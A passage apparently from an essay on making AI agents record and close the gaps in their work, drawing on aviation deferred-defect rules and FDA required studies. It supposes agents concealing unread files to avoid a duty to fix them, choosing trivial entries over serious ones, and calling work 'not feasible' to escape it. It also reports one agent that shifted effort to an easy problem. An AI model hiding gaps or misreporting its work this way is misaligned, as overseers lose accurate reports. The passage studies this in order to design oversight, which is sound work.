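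Researchers could test whether a duty to close disclosed gaps makes agents hide them. They could use file reviews, where a log records how many files each agent left unread. They could tell one group of agents that listing a gap has no consequences, another that whoever lists a gap has to close it, and a third that a different agent will have to close it. If agents in the second group list fewer gaps because they leave fewer files unread, the duty is working. If they leave just as many files unread but list fewer of them, the duty is leading them to hide gaps.

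### Whether trivial entries would crowd out serious ones

Agents also tend to pick easy work from a list. In another of the research tasks, an agent had to estimate physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average improvement over a reference method. After four attempts the average was −2.03, almost entirely because one problem scored −12.1. The agent correctly identified that problem as the most important, but after failing to improve it, spent its remaining effort on a problem where it already beat the reference method. That problem's score rose from 0.38 to 0.79, which raised the average by 0.07, about as much as moving the worst score from −12.1 to −11.7 would have.

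An agent with 30 open entries could easily spend all afternoon renaming variables and leave the refund function for later. Deadlines limit this, but they don't stop entries from accumulating. If agents open 20 entries a day and close each one on its tenth day, there will always be about 200 open and none overdue.

Many open items can be dangerous together even if each is acceptable alone. Airbus describes an A330 that took off, as its list allowed, with one engine unable to supply air to pressurize the cabin. The other engine's air supply failed during the flight, and the crew had to make an emergency descent and divert. The list had allowed the flight only if a small auxiliary engine could also supply air, and this backup limited the harm from the second failure. UK CAA's *AMC M.A.301(b) Continuing airworthiness tasks* asks airlines to consider the cumulative effect of the defects they defer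 on an aircraft.

Airlines can keep minor items from getting in the way by managing equipment that has no effect on safe flight in a separate program for nonessential items. Agents could do something similar by using the second part of the entry. If an agent can't name a conclusion that a gap affects, it should write an ordinary note instead, as it usually would for a confusing variable name. An unread payment file would always qualify as an entry.

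Agents might still exaggerate or play down a gap's importance. Airlines have less freedom to do this because a group of specialists led by the FAA develops a master list of repair limits for each type of aircraft, and an airline may set shorter limits but not longer ones. A software team could decide in advance that unread payment code must be read within three days, and agents could shorten that limit but not extend it. The team could also cap the number of open entries, so that once the cap is reached, an agent would have to close one before deferring anything else.

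### Gaps that nobody can close

Some gaps look permanent only because they are assigned to an agent that can't close them. In the security audit by Smyth and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna could not see the running service's configuration. Someone at the company presumably could, so the entry for that gap should be assigned to that person.

Some gaps will remain no matter who is responsible for them, and drug regulation allows for this. The FDA can release a company from a required study that is no longer feasible or would no longer provide useful information. In fiscal year 2024, it closed 237 required studies. Companies had fulfilled 156 of these. The FDA released companies from 62 because the study was no longer feasible or the drug had been withdrawn, and it replaced the other 19 with revised requirements.

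Counting these outcomes separately keeps progress from looking better than it is. Of the studies required in fiscal year 2018, 56% were closed by September 2024, but companies had fulfilled only 35%. A list of agents' entries should also separate completed work from abandoned work. An agent that abandons work should change its conclusion to match. For example, if it can't get access to a rival system, it can close the entry on the missing comparison by withdrawing its claim to be better than that system. Someone other than the agent should approve this, because the agent could otherwise use "not feasible" as an excuse as easily as "future work".

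For some gaps, a trigger works better than a date. The FDA approves certain drugs based on animal studies because testing whether they work in people would be unethical or impractical, as with treatments for rare emergencies. The company must still study the drug in people, but it can do so only if such an emergency occurs. Similarly, a software team may be unable to reproduce a timing error before launch because the error appears only under heavy traffic. The team could set the trigger at the first day with more than 100,000 orders, assign one engineer to check that day's records for duplicate payments, and have the system return to the previous version if nobody has checked by the next morning.
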